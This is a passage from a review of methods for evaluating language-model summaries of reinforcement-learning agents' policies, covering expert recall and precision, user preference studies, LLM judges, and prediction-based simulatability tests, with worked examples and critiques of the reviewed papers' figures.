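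Recall measures how much of what the experts wrote also appears in the SySLLM summary:

Recall = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/|Eⱼ|) Σ_{k ∈ Eⱼ} max_{k′ ∈ L} match(k, k′)

Here m is the number of experts, Eⱼ is the set of key points from expert j, and L is the set of key points in the SySLLM summary. Each expert point gets the score of its best match in L. For example, if five of an expert's six points are fully matched and the sixth is half matched, the recall for that expert is 5.5/6, or 0.917.

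Precision measures how many of the SySLLM points the experts accept:

Precision = (1/|L|) Σ_{k ∈ L} maxⱼ match(k, Eⱼ)

A SySLLM point can be correct even if no expert thought of it. The researchers therefore showed each expert the SySLLM points missing from the expert's own summary and asked whether they agreed fully, partly or not at all. They used the same three scores for these answers.

| Agent | Mean recall | Range across experts | Mean precision | Range across experts |
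|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock, goal-directed | 0.687 | 0.500–0.917 | 0.864 | 0.864 (all three) |
| Unlock, short-sighted | 0.878 | 0.800–1.000 | 0.839 | 0.807–0.923 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 0.739 | 0.583–0.833 | 0.769 | 0.692–0.923 |
| Lava Gap | 0.794 | 0.667–0.929 | 0.811 | 0.769–0.846 |
| Red-Blue Doors | 0.871 | 0.857–0.900 | 0.834 | 0.767–0.867 |
| Crossing | 0.914 | 0.750–1.000 | 0.795 | 0.731–0.846 |
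| Crafter, trained | 0.931 | 0.917–0.938 | 0.871 | 0.857–0.893 |
| Crafter, random | 0.902 | 0.778–1.000 | 0.929 | 0.857–0.958 |

Across all eight agents, recall averages 0.840 and precision 0.839. The paper's text lists the highest precision as 0.864, for the short-sighted agent, but in the table that figure belongs to the goal-directed agent, and the random Crafter agent has a higher one. The text also lists Crossing as the agent with the highest recall, although the trained Crafter agent has 0.931. These sentences were probably left over from an earlier version without Crafter. The conclusion that both measures are "consistently above 0.8" is also wrong, since four of the eight agents have at least one mean below 0.8.

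Three of the means also do not match the individual scores. Averaging the three experts' scores gives a recall of 0.889 for Crossing, and precisions of 0.859 for the short-sighted agent and 0.911 for the random Crafter agent. The corrections barely change the overall averages, which become 0.836 and 0.839.

A bigger discrepancy is that the printed precision formula takes the most favourable expert for each point, while the table gives a separate precision for each expert and averages the three. For Dynamic Obstacles the average is 0.769, but the printed formula would give at least 0.923, the figure for the most generous expert alone. Averaging is stricter and probably the better choice.

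Recall depends a lot on which expert is asked. The same summary of the goal-directed agent scored 0.500 against one expert and 0.917 against another. With about six points per expert, a single half-match changes the score by about 8 percentage points. Scoring each expert's summary against the other experts' in the same way would provide a useful baseline. If the experts matched each other at about 0.7, a summary with a recall of 0.687 would be about as good as an expert's.

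Admoni and colleagues report that the experts gave identical match scores 70% of the time and that Gwet's AC1 was 0.72. Like the better-known Cohen's kappa, AC1 corrects for chance agreement. Both equal (p − e)/(1 − e), where p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They estimate e differently, and AC1 is more stable when most answers fall into one category, as they do here.

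The correction for chance can only lower the observed agreement, so an AC1 of 0.72 cannot come from an agreement of 0.70. The 70% is probably the share of points on which all three experts agreed, whereas AC1 is based on agreement between pairs of experts. If two of the three agreed on each remaining point, the pairs agreed 80% of the time, and an AC1 of 0.72 is quite possible. That would be decent agreement, but the three experts watched the same video, so they would also agree about anything it misrepresented.

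### What agreement with experts measures

The scores measure agreement with people who watched two minutes of video of the agent. If the video played at five steps a second, for example, it showed 600 steps, which is about 30 episodes of the goal-directed agent, 13 of the short-sighted agent or fewer than three of the trained Crafter agent. A behaviour that occurs in one in twenty of the goal-directed agent's episodes would then have a 21% chance of not appearing in the video. The paper describes the videos as showing representative trajectories, and if someone selected typical episodes, rare behaviour was even less likely to appear.

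The summariser read 50 episodes, so it could have found something true that the experts never saw. If an expert then marks that point as unmatched, precision falls and the point counts as a possible hallucination. Behaviour that neither the experts nor the summariser mentions has no effect on either score. For example, if the video contained no failed episodes, leaving failures out of the summary would not reduce its recall.

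Experts and language models can also make the same mistake for the same reason. Both know how Unlock should be solved, so both can guess much of the summary. The shared instructions increase the overlap by steering both towards the same topics. A simple control would be to have a model write a summary from the task description alone and score it against the same experts. Comparing its recall with the 0.840 would show how much of that score comes from watching the agent.

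Precision has a different weakness, because it is easier to agree with a sensible sentence than to think of it. Let s be the share of true points that experts accept and f the share of false points that they accept. If a share t of all points is true, the experts accept a = ts + (1 − t)f of them, so

t = (a − f)/(s − f)

If experts accepted every true point but also 30% of the false ones, a precision of 0.839 would mean that only about 77% of the points are true, ignoring the half marks. The 30% is invented, but researchers could measure the real rate by mixing in statements known to be false, such as the claim that the agent turns away from visible keys.

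Admoni and colleagues quote only one hallucination, the claim that the Crossing agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". All three experts rejected it. MiniGrid has no action for checking, and the agent receives its whole window at every step, so there is no checking to see. The claim is probably true if it only means that nearby walls influence the agent's choices, but a video is poor evidence for or against that.

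The random Crafter agent has the highest precision in the table, perhaps partly because the claims in its summary are easy to accept. Much of the summary describes things the agent fails to do, such as fighting or crafting complex tools. Two minutes without any fighting seem to confirm that the agent fails to fight, but a competent agent might also go two minutes without fighting.

Experts may well still be the best reference available for abstract claims about strategy. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, points out that natural-language explanations have no ground truth to compare them with. Someone who knows the game has to decide what would be evidence that the trained Crafter agent is "survival-oriented" before any count can settle the question. An expert can also recognise that gathering wood, placing a table and making a pickaxe belong to one plan, which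 a list of action frequencies would not reveal.

This argument is more convincing for judging what a claim means than for judging whether it is true. An expert is well placed to decide that a survival-oriented agent should drink before its water runs low and avoid zombies when its health is poor. A program can then count how often the agent does so in a thousand episodes, more than any expert will watch. If a claim can't be defined this way, experts should at least see a larger random sample of episodes, including failures.

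### Preferring text to video clips

Admoni and colleagues also compared their summaries with selected video clips in a study of 192 people recruited online. The clips came from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a variant of the HIGHLIGHTS algorithm. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, define the importance of a state s as

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The algorithm keeps the states where this gap between the best and the worst action is largest. Important states are often alike, so HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one if the new state is more important.

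Amir and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS by asking people to choose which of several agents should play a version of Pac-Man on their behalf. Participants picked the better agent significantly more often after watching HIGHLIGHTS clips than after watching random clips or the first ones the agent produced.

The method suits Unlock less well than Pac-Man, where a wrong move next to a ghost can end the game. In Unlock, a wrong turn usually adds two steps, one for the turn and one to undo it, which lowers the return by about 0.03. Dropping the key lowers it by about the same amount. Most states are therefore about equally important by this formula, and the selected clips may be little better than random ones.

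In the preference task, each participant first watched a 120-second video of full episodes by either the goal-directed or the short-sighted agent. They then rated a SySLLM summary and a HIGHLIGHTS video of that agent. Half saw the text first. Participants rated the text more favourably on all eight questionnaire statements, and the overall difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (t = 13.99). In a direct comparison, 75.5% of participants said the text gave a better understanding of the agent. The mean strength of preference was 5.97 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

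The last two figures are hard to reconcile if 1 means a strong preference for the video and 7 a strong preference for the text. On that scale, the standard deviation of 1.44 is possible only if the quarter who chose the video gave ratings just below neutral on average. The description in the 2025 version could also mean that people rated how strongly they preferred whichever summary they had chosen. Either way, a clear majority preferred the text.

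Participants may have preferred the text partly because they had already watched two minutes of the agent, so another video gave them less new information than a page of text. The task left out the random agent, so it did not test whether people still prefer text when there is no strategy to describe.

Only one of the eight statements is about accuracy, specifically whether the summary matched the video the participant had just seen. Another is about whether the summary provides insights that are "not immediately apparent from watching the demonstration video alone". Participants could rate a summary highly on that statement because of an invented insight, since they have no way to check it. The other six are about matters such as clarity, completeness and satisfaction.

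The written comments show the same problem. One participant had noticed that the agent sometimes turned for no apparent reason and added, "The summary explains why." Another praised the text for describing information that is not visible in the video. The study did not test whether these explanations were true. Because the policy samples its actions, some odd turns happen only by chance, and a summary that gives another reason for them misleads the reader.

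A third participant wrote that the summary had revealed a maze strategy of always turning right at a wall. The published summary of the short-sighted agent describes a "right-wall method", but in the usual method of that name, a walker keeps their right hand on the wall and turns left when the way ahead is blocked. The two versions predict opposite turns in a corner. Counting the turns in the log would show which version, if either, fits the agent, but the participant was satisfied without this check. Similarly, in a study of goal identification, users' ratings of explanations did not track how accurately they identified the agent's goal.

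### Language models as judges

Experts are slow and expensive, so many researchers now ask a language model to judge explanations instead. The prompt usually contains a scoring scale, some evidence and the text to be judged, and the model returns a score with a short justification. The test of this method that comes closest to policy summaries is a University of Luxembourg benchmark, *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had language models explain single actions by agents in two simple physics tasks. They then compared model judges with human scores on one of the tasks, Lunar Lander, in which the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft on a pad.

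The judges were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, all now several generations old. The prompt contained the agent's observation, its action, the physical effects of that action, the explanation, and an estimate of how much each part of the observation influenced the choice. Each judge scored the explanation from 0 to 2 on soundness (whether its logic and physics are correct) and on fidelity (whether it names the features that mattered most). The final score was the one that at least two judges gave. If all three disagreed, it was the highest of their scores, which made the panel more lenient.

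The abstract reports a weighted kappa of 0.77 between the judges and the human scores, but the results table has 0.627 for soundness and 0.611 for fidelity. Weighted kappa treats a disagreement between 0 and 2 as worse than one between 1 and 2. The judges gave the same soundness score as the humans for 76% of the 198 explanations, but a judge that always gave a 2 would have matched the humans 75% of the time, because the humans gave 148 of the explanations a 2.

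The judges were least accurate on the flawed explanations. They correctly identified only one of the 12 that the humans considered partly sound. They identified 25 of the 38 unsound ones but gave another seven (18%) full marks.

Belouadah and colleagues then inserted typical mistakes into correct explanations, which raised the number of unsound ones from 38 to 95. The judges caught 76 of the 95, or 80%. If their verdicts on the original 38 stayed the same, they caught 51 of the 57 new ones, or 89%, compared with 66% of the original ones. The inserted mistakes were probably easier to spot, so any test that uses planted errors, including the one suggested above for experts, is likely to make the judge look better than it is. The researchers instead take the 80% as a sign that judges are more reliable on a balanced set, but the share of unsound explanations that a judge catches does not depend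 on how many sound ones there are.

Most of the judges' mistakes on partly sound explanations had two causes. The judges took wording too literally, for example by treating "assists rightward movement" as a contradiction of "increases rightward movement". They also gave full marks to fluent explanations with a few correct details, even when the rest was vague. The second is a serious problem for policy summaries, which typically mix several accurate statements with some loose ones in the same confident tone. Judging one claim at a time should help with this too.

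The literal reading mostly disappeared when the judge came from the same model family as the writer. Belouadah and colleagues suggest giving such judges more weight. This is risky, because models from one family probably share misconceptions as well as vocabulary. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) lists known biases of language-model judges, including preferences for output from their own family, longer answers, eloquent answers and answers in a particular position. It also cites work by Lee and colleagues in which language models, unlike people, marked down expressions of uncertainty. A judge with this bias would prefer "always turns left" to "turns left in about 60% of cases", even if the second describes the agent correctly.

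A good judge can still be very useful for choosing between drafts. In one of the Luxembourg experiments, a model wrote an explanation, criticised it, revised it and scored the versions, and the highest-scoring version became the final explanation. When LLaMA 3.1 70B did every step, humans rated the final explanations of Lunar Lander actions 1.22 out of 2 for soundness on average. This rose to 1.90 with DeepSeek R1 as the scorer, but only to 1.27 with R1 used just for the criticism.

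Evidence from other fields on language models as judges is mixed. *BiasTrace* (2026) used DeepSeek-V3.2 to label behaviours in the written reasoning of language models. The model's kappa with human annotators was 0.64 to 0.84 for some labels, such as overthinking, but 0.30 to 0.46 for others, and the researchers dropped two labels that stayed below 0.3. A language model judging policy summaries could be just as uneven. For example, it might judge reliably whether the agent opens doors but very poorly whether it explores efficiently.

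In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), language models judged whether extracts from court documents were enough to justify the outcome. They reached at best fair agreement with a legal expert (a kappa of 0.2 to 0.4) and often disagreed with each other about the same document. With only 30 documents, even the fair agreement is uncertain. *Rule2Text* (2025) compared Gemini 2.0 Flash with three human annotators as judges of 100 explanations of rules mined from databases of facts, and reports promising agreement. The judge's task was probably easier there, because the rule being explained is short and can go into the prompt in full.

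That difference matters for policy summaries because a policy does not fit into a prompt. The Luxembourg judges saw the effects of each action, which served as a partial answer key. The nearest equivalent for a policy summary is a table of counts from held-out episodes. A judge that receives only the summary and a description of the task can assess only whether the summary is plausible, and language models are good at producing plausible text. In the Crafter benchmark by Kim and colleagues, explanations from an unaided language model scored 0.99 for fluency and 0.14 for faithfulness.

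A language model judge's explanation of its score is weak evidence that the score is sound. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critical review, reports that asking judges to explain their scores can bring the scores closer to human ones, but that none of the studies it covers tested whether the explanations were faithful. A judge may give a good reason for a score it reached in some other way, just as a policy summary may give a plausible but wrong account of how the agent acts.

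Before relying on a judge, researchers should test it on a few hundred claims that a program has already marked true or false by counting, with separate results for each kind of claim. They can then correct its verdicts with the same formula as for experts. The Luxembourg judges gave full marks to 84% of the sound explanations and 18% of the unsound ones. If a judge with those rates passed 70% of the claims in a batch of summaries, the estimated share of true claims would be (0.70 − 0.18)/(0.84 − 0.18), or 79%. The correction applies to the whole batch and cannot identify which claims are false.

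## Predicting the agent's actions in held-out episodes

An evaluator can give a person or language model the summary and a situation from a held-out episode, ask them to predict the agent's next action, and compare the prediction with the recorded action. This measures simulatability, which is how well a reader can predict the agent's actions with the help of the summary. Readers don't have to judge whether the summary is right, and nobody has to choose a threshold for "consistently" or "efficiently", because readers decide what such words imply in each situation. Language models can make thousands of these predictions at little expense.

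### Measuring the gain

A reader who knows the task can predict many actions without any summary. If the agent is facing the locked door with the key in hand, almost anyone would expect it to open the door. The reader therefore makes each prediction under two conditions, once with the environment description alone and once with the summary added. The gain is the difference in accuracy:

Gain = (1/n) Σᵢ ( 𝟙[r(xᵢ, D, S) = aᵢ] − 𝟙[r(xᵢ, D) = aᵢ] )

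Here n is the number of test situations, xᵢ is one of them, and aᵢ is the agent's action in it. D is the environment description, S is the summary, and r is the reader's prediction. 𝟙[…] equals 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same two-phase design to test explanations of language models' answers, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies it to both human and model readers. People have to predict without the summary first because they would remember it, whereas a language model can start afresh for the second prediction.

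Accuracy is a rather blunt measure for the Unlock agents, because they draw their actions from probabilities. If the policy turns left 60% of the time in some situation and right 40%, even a reader who knows these numbers can expect to be right only 60% of the time. The alternative is to ask the reader for a probability for every action and to score the one given to the action that the agent took:

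Gain in bits = (1/n) Σᵢ log₂ [ q(aᵢ | xᵢ, D, S) / q(aᵢ | xᵢ, D) ]

In this formula, q is the probability the reader gives to the agent's action. The numerator uses the reader's probability with the summary, and the denominator uses the probability without it. If the summary doubles this probability in every situation, the gain is one bit. Readers get the best expected score by stating the policy's own probabilities, so overconfidence and excessive caution both lower the expected score. If a reader gives 0% to an action that the agent then takes, the score becomes infinitely bad, so the evaluator has to set a minimum probability, such as 1%.

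The random agent's summary improves log loss but not expected accuracy. It correctly describes the behaviour as unstructured, but no description can raise expected accuracy above one in six. Suppose a reader without the summary expects a competent agent and assigns 70% probability to the sensible action and 6% to each of the other five. This reader's log loss averages 3.47 bits per step, compared with 2.58 bits for a reader who believes the summary and assigns one sixth to every action. The summary therefore reduces log loss by about 0.9 bits per step.

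### Choosing the episodes and situations

The evaluator has to hold out whole episodes, not single steps. Splitting steps at random could put step 11 of an episode in the summariser's buffer and step 12 in the test. Both steps come from the same room, so a summary could score well by describing the recorded rooms. For example, if the key was on the left in most of the 50 recorded rooms, the sentence "the agent tends to go left" would predict many of the remaining steps but fail in new rooms. The held-out episodes also need new random seeds, or the environment will generate the same rooms again.

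As with the log for checking claims, the reader should see a picture or a full list of tiles, not just captions. A reader given the same faulty captions as the summariser could predict the agent's actions correctly from a false summary.

Some actions are much more common than others. An agent crossing a room mostly moves forward, so a reader who always predicts "forward" can score fairly well without knowing anything else about the policy. The evaluator should therefore report the accuracy of always predicting the most frequent action in the summariser's episodes. The evaluator can also choose test situations in which every action is equally common, as Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) did in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*. In one of their two tasks, they also left out situations with several equally good actions, where a reader could understand the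 agent perfectly and still pick the wrong one.

Situations in which competent policies act differently are the most useful for testing a summary. Every competent Unlock agent opens the door when it has the key and is facing the door, so predicting that action does not test the summary. When neither the key nor the door is in view, one competent agent might turn left, another might turn right and a third might walk forward. The evaluator can find such situations by running several trained policies on the same observations and keeping the observations for which the policies' most probable actions differ.

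Keeping only the situations that the reader got wrong without the summary can make a useless summary appear to help. Accuracy without the summary is 0% in those situations by construction. If a reader who guesses at random among six actions guesses again after reading a blank page, about 17% of the new guesses will be right, and the blank page will appear to raise accuracy by 17 percentage points.

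### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator picks 200 situations from 50 new episodes of an Unlock agent. In 120 of the situations, the key or the door is in view, and the agent does what most people would expect. In the other 80, neither is in view, and the agent turns left 60 times, moves forward 12 times and turns right 8 times. A reader without a summary assumes that the agent explores by moving forward.

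| What the reader has | Correct, key or door in view (of 120) | Correct, neither in view (of 80) | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment description only | 108 | 12 | 60% | – |
| + "It finds the key efficiently and opens the door" | 108 | 12 | 60% | 0 |
| + "It turns left until it sees a key or door" | 108 | 60 | 84% | +24 |
| + "It turns right until it sees a key or door" | 108 | 8 | 58% | −2 |

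If the agent moves forward in 90 of the first 120 situations, always predicting "forward" is right 51% of the time. Predicting from the environment description alone is therefore 9 percentage points more accurate than always predicting the most frequent action.

The sentence about finding the key efficiently may be entirely true, but its gain is zero because the reader already expected that. The false sentence about turning right lowers accuracy by only 2 points because the reader was already wrong in most of those situations. A false summary can therefore lead to almost the same accuracy as one that tells the reader nothing new.

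The log-likelihood separates true and false summaries better. Suppose that when neither object is in view, a reader without a summary gives 50% to moving forward and 20% to each turn. A reader with a summary that names a turn direction gives 80% to that direction and 8% each to moving forward and the other turn. The true summary then raises the log-likelihood by about 1 bit per situation over these 80 situations, and the false one lowers it by about 1.2 bits.

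The gain also depends on the mix of situations. If only 20 of the 200 had neither object in view, the sentence about turning left would be just as true, but its gain would drop from 24 points to 6. Publishing results for each kind of situation is therefore better than publishing a single average. The margin of error should be calculated by resampling whole episodes, as for single claims.

### Explanations that give away the answer

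Prediction tests first became common for explanations of single decisions, where they have a weakness called leakage. For example, a reader given the explanation "it turned left because the way ahead was blocked" can predict the left turn by copying the words, even if the agent turned for a different reason.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed a correction in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They tested explanations of language models' answers to common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) and of their classifications of whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI). The reader, another language model, predicted each answer from the input and the explanation together, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone. They counted an explanation as leaking if the reader could predict the answer from it alone.

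For each example i, let gᵢ be 1 if the explanation turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the opposite, and 0 if it makes no difference. The leakage-adjusted score (LAS) is

LAS = ½ (average gᵢ over leaking explanations + average gᵢ over non-leaking explanations)

The two groups count equally, regardless of size. This matters because most explanations leak, including about 85% of the human-written ones for CommonsenseQA and 97% of those for SNLI.

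The adjustment can reverse a ranking. With one model's explanations, the reader predicted 92.3% of the CommonsenseQA answers, slightly more than the 90.1% with human-written explanations. But that model's LAS was −1.3 points, with a margin of error of 4, while the human-written explanations scored 14.7. The model's explanations seem mostly to have revealed the answer.

The correction is only partial, because a leaking explanation still raises the score whenever the reader would otherwise have been wrong. Suppose a reader is right 60% of the time without explanations, 90% of the explanations state the answer, and the rest are useless. The raw gain is 36 points. The gain is 40 points in the leaking group and 0 in the other, so the LAS, which is the average of the two, is still 20 points.

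Leakage is also hard to detect. Three of the researchers took the reader's role for 600 examples and could infer the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations that the model reader had classified as non-leaking. In a separate test, crowd workers rated the quality of explanations. Whether an explanation leaked predicted their ratings better than anything else Hase and colleagues measured, and the ratings did not track LAS well. This is another reason to distrust preference as evidence of faithfulness.

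A policy summary has an advantage here. The summariser writes it before the evaluator picks the test situations, so it cannot contain the answer to any one of them. The closest equivalent is a sentence such as "the agent mostly moves forward", which helps by naming the most frequent action. The evaluator can detect this by giving the reader the summary without the situation. If the accuracy stays the same, the summary conveys little more than how common each action is. (A reader with another agent's summary is a useful control for the opposite problem, in which any text about a competent agent would help.)

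### Training an explainer on its readers' predictions

Readers' predictions can also be used to train an explainer. In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write explanations from which other models could infer an agent's decision. One of their tasks was StarCraft micromanagement, in which two small teams of units fight and each unit moves, stops or attacks a particular enemy. They trained a policy for this task with reinforcement learning and recorded it playing. They then gave the explainer four consecutive steps, but hid the last action so that the explainer could not simply restate it. The explainer had to analyse the situation in a way that pointed to the hidden action.

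Three small language models scored each possible action based on the situation and the explanation. Yang and colleagues trained a separate reward model on these scores to estimate how strongly an explanation points to each action. The explainer received a reward for pointing to the true action, and each sentence received credit for how much it strengthened the evidence for that action. The reward model was a rectified flow, a type of generative model that turns random noise into samples from a learned distribution. The researchers used it because the small language models often misjudged explanations, and they hoped it would filter out some of these errors.

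They also applied the method to multiple-choice questions on professional knowledge (from MMLU) and mathematics (from MathQA). In the final test, GPT-4o had to infer the decision from the explanation.

| Version | StarCraft | MMLU | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 76.4% | 77.2% | 80.4% |
| Full method, with stated decisions masked | 74.3% | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| No credit for single sentences | 75.2% | 75.7% | 77.3% |
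| Reward model without its attention layer | 66.2% | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| Rewards directly from the small readers | 64.0% | 70.3% | 69.4% |
| Imitation of example explanations only | 58.2% | 68.9% | 66.7% |

Removing the attention layer unsurprisingly lowers accuracy, because the reward model takes in the text through that layer. Taking the rewards directly from the small readers instead of the reward model also makes a large difference, lowering accuracy on StarCraft by 12.4 points. Assigning credit to individual sentences matters much less.

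Some explanations named the decision, although the method was designed to prevent this. Masking those words lowered accuracy by only 2 to 4 points, so simple copying is not the main cause of the high accuracy. However, Yang and colleagues do not report how often GPT-4o infers the decision without an explanation, so these figures do not show how much the explanations improve accuracy. A reader might predict many actions from the three earlier steps alone, because a StarCraft unit that has just attacked an enemy often attacks it again.

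The human evaluation covered only MathQA. Each of 45 participants read explanations for three questions and chose the answer each one seemed to support. They chose correctly 89.2% of the time with the full method, compared with 63.5% and 59.1% for explanations from two other training methods. About 60% also considered the full method's explanations the most logical. However, a clear worked solution to a mathematics problem will lead people to the right answer whether or not it reflects how any agent reached it, so the result is weak evidence about explanations of a StarCraft policy.

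Yang and colleagues argue that this kind of training makes explanations faithful in a functional sense, because the explanations reproduce the policy's outputs. That is fair for the predicted actions, but the reward does not depend on whether the reasons are true. In one of their StarCraft examples, a unit with no enemies in view moves north. An earlier version of the explainer predicted that it would go east to restore the formation. After training, the explainer predicts north and gives "better cover or better line-of-sight" as possible reasons. But the recorded state contains positions, health and weapon cooldowns, and nothing about cover. The new explanation predicts the move correctly, but the same reasons could be given equally well for any other direction.

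When the action is hidden, the explainer has to guess what the agent did and then argue for that guess, so the text is at best an account of the explainer's own reasoning. Training could also produce phrases that act as signals to particular readers, much like the highlighted punctuation marks in Jacovi and Goldberg's example. Hase and colleagues had earlier trained explainers for predictability while penalising leakage. With the more stable of their two training methods, leakage for one model on CommonsenseQA fell from 86% to 75%, but only one of four changes in LAS was statistically significant.

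### Right predictions and wrong explanations

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, tried to tie the explanation more closely to the policy. They trained a decision tree, a set of nested yes-or-no questions, to imitate the agent. The questions and answers that lead to the tree's chosen action in a given situation form a decision path, which a language model turns into prose.

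Their main test environment is a grid of 20 rooms in which a medic and an engineer search for victims under rubble. The agents followed one of three hand-written strategies, so the researchers knew the true reason for every action. Rescue agents remove rubble and treat victims as soon as they find them, search agents explore every room first, and fixed agents follow a set route regardless of what they find. GPT-4 explained the current action and then predicted the next one from its own explanation.

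The table compares explanations based on decision paths, on recorded states and actions, and on the task description and current situation alone. For the rescue and search agents, it covers ambiguous situations, in which both strategies lead to the same current action but different next actions. Each of those entries is based on only 20 situations, so a 10-point difference is two situations.

| Strategy | Basis of the explanation | Strategy identified | Next action predicted |
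|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | Decision path | 90% | 85% |
| Rescue | Recorded states and actions | 60% | 80% |
| Rescue | Neither | 70% | 80% |
| Search | Decision path | 90% | 90% |
| Search | Recorded states and actions | 0% | 5% |
| Search | Neither | 0% | 30% |
| Fixed route | Decision path | 80% | 40% |
| Fixed route | Recorded states and actions | 5% | 65% |
| Fixed route | Neither | 0% | 35% |

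GPT-4 apparently assumed that agents in a rescue task try to rescue people. This was true of the rescue agents, so all three kinds of explanation led to good predictions for them, but only the decision path corrected the assumption for the search agents. A test with rescue agents alone would have missed nearly all of the difference between the explanations, which is why it is important to test situations where sensible policies differ.

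With recorded states and actions from the fixed agents, GPT-4 identified the repeated movement north and south and predicted 65% of the next actions, but it almost never identified that the agent was following a set route. With decision paths, it usually identified the set route but predicted only 40% of the actions, because a path contains the rules for the current action and often nothing about the next one. Prediction accuracy therefore does not show whether an explanation is right.

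Zhang and colleagues also counted hallucinations, meaning false statements in the explanations and predictions. Explanations based on decision paths contained far fewer. Explanations based on recorded states and actions sometimes contained more than those based on neither decision paths nor recorded data, perhaps because a model with little information made fewer specific claims. However, they found no significant correlation between hallucination rate and prediction accuracy. A false detail about a room the agent is not heading for doesn't affect the prediction, so it can't be detected by measuring prediction accuracy.

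In the study's human experiment, 29 participants watched an agent move, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted again. Explanations from decision paths led to significantly better predictions than no explanation, explanations from recorded states and actions, or a mechanical rendering of the path. The paper's appendix gives odds ratios of 14, 18 and 4 for these comparisons, in that order. An odds ratio of 4 would raise accuracy from 50% to 80%, and one of 14 would raise it from 50% to 93%. The main text assigns the same ratios to different comparisons. The appendix version seems more plausible because it shows the smallest advantage over the mechanical rendering, which contains the same rules as the decision-path explanations.

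Participants predicted the agent's actions about as well with explanations from decision paths as with those written by a human expert, but the evidence for this is weak. Only 16 pairs of predictions differed in correctness, and the published p-value of 0.455 implies that they split 10 to 6. Even a split of 12 to 4 would not have been significant.

Participants' preferences again did not match their prediction accuracy. They predicted far better with explanations from decision paths than with those from recorded states and actions, but showed no significant preference for them. Some explained afterwards that an explanation could be acceptable even if it did not match this agent's strategy, because it might be valid for another agent. The data do not firmly support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that people cannot reliably detect hallucinations. The odds ratio between real and perceived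 hallucinations was 1.6, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 10, which is also consistent with quite good detection.

### When the reader is at fault

A wrong prediction can also be the reader's mistake. In *Mental Modelling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) measured how well different language models predict the same agents. The models received a task description and the agent's recent states, actions and rewards, but no policy summary, so differences in their accuracy reflect only their ability as readers.

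| Task | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 69% | 81% | 87% |
| Acrobot | 45% | 46% | 65% |
| Pendulum | 4% | 17% | 12% |

In MountainCar, the agent must drive a weak car out of a valley by first building up momentum. In Acrobot it swings up a two-part arm, and in Pendulum it balances a pole. The first two tasks have three actions, so random guessing is right a third of the time. For Pendulum, the models had to place the action in one of ten ranges, and the smallest model did worse than random guessing. On MountainCar and Acrobot, testing the same summary with Llama 3 8B instead of Llama 3 70B could have changed the accuracy by 18 to 20 points.

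Lu and colleagues also read the models' reasoning for 50 MountainCar steps. Llama 3 8B made mathematical errors in 25 of them, such as ignoring minus signs and so placing a car at −0.57 past the goal at 0.5. GPT-4o made none. These models are all very old now, and a current model would rarely make such mistakes.

Biased expectations are probably a more lasting problem. Near the end of a MountainCar episode, the agent keeps accelerating right towards the goal. GPT-3.5 predicted that it would brake by accelerating left to avoid overshooting, although overshooting does not matter in this task. Showing it more of the agent's past steps made almost no difference. The prompt may have strengthened this bias by describing the agent as "optimally trained". A reader told this will tend to predict the best action it can think of, even if the summary describes a clumsy habit. The environment description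 in a prediction test should therefore not mention how good the agent is.

A stronger reader does not always make a summary look better. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested language models' explanations of their own unusual behaviour and mistakes, using five readers that ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Before the models were trained to explain themselves, their explanations did not improve the readers' predictions. After training, the explanations helped the weak readers and hurt the strong ones. The trained models made confident, specific statements about what would change their behaviour, and these were often wrong. Relying on them did more harm to strong readers, which could already predict well.

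*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion because explanations improved predictions for every model it evaluated. It tested predictions about related inputs from datasets such as heart-disease records, where a statement about which feature matters probably carries over easily from one case to the next. It also introduces a normalised measure of the gain, meant to stay informative as models become more capable. Some such adjustment is necessary because a reader who is already right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points, even from a perfect summary.

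An evaluator can separate the reader's mistakes from errors in the summary by first testing the reader on a scripted agent. For example, the evaluator could program an Unlock agent to turn left until it sees the key, take the shortest route to it and then do the same for the door, and give the reader exactly this description. If the reader still predicts only 80% of the actions, the other 20% are the reader's mistakes, and the evaluator should not mark down a summary of a trained agent for a similar shortfall.

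### Readers who copy and readers who infer a goal

Even competent readers can make different predictions from the same information. Lage and colleagues studied this by giving two kinds of computer reader summaries made up of example situations and the agent's actions in them. An imitating reader predicts the action that the agent took in the most similar examples. A goal-inferring reader uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer which rewards would explain the agent's actions, then plans a route to those rewards.

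The researchers selected examples to suit each kind of reader and tested every pairing of examples and reader in a grid world with coloured tiles and in a simulator of HIV treatment. In the situations later used with people, the computer readers predicted 67% to 100% of the actions from examples chosen for their own method, but only 11% to 33% from examples chosen for the other method. All the examples showed the same agent's actual behaviour, so the difference came entirely from whether the examples suited the reader.

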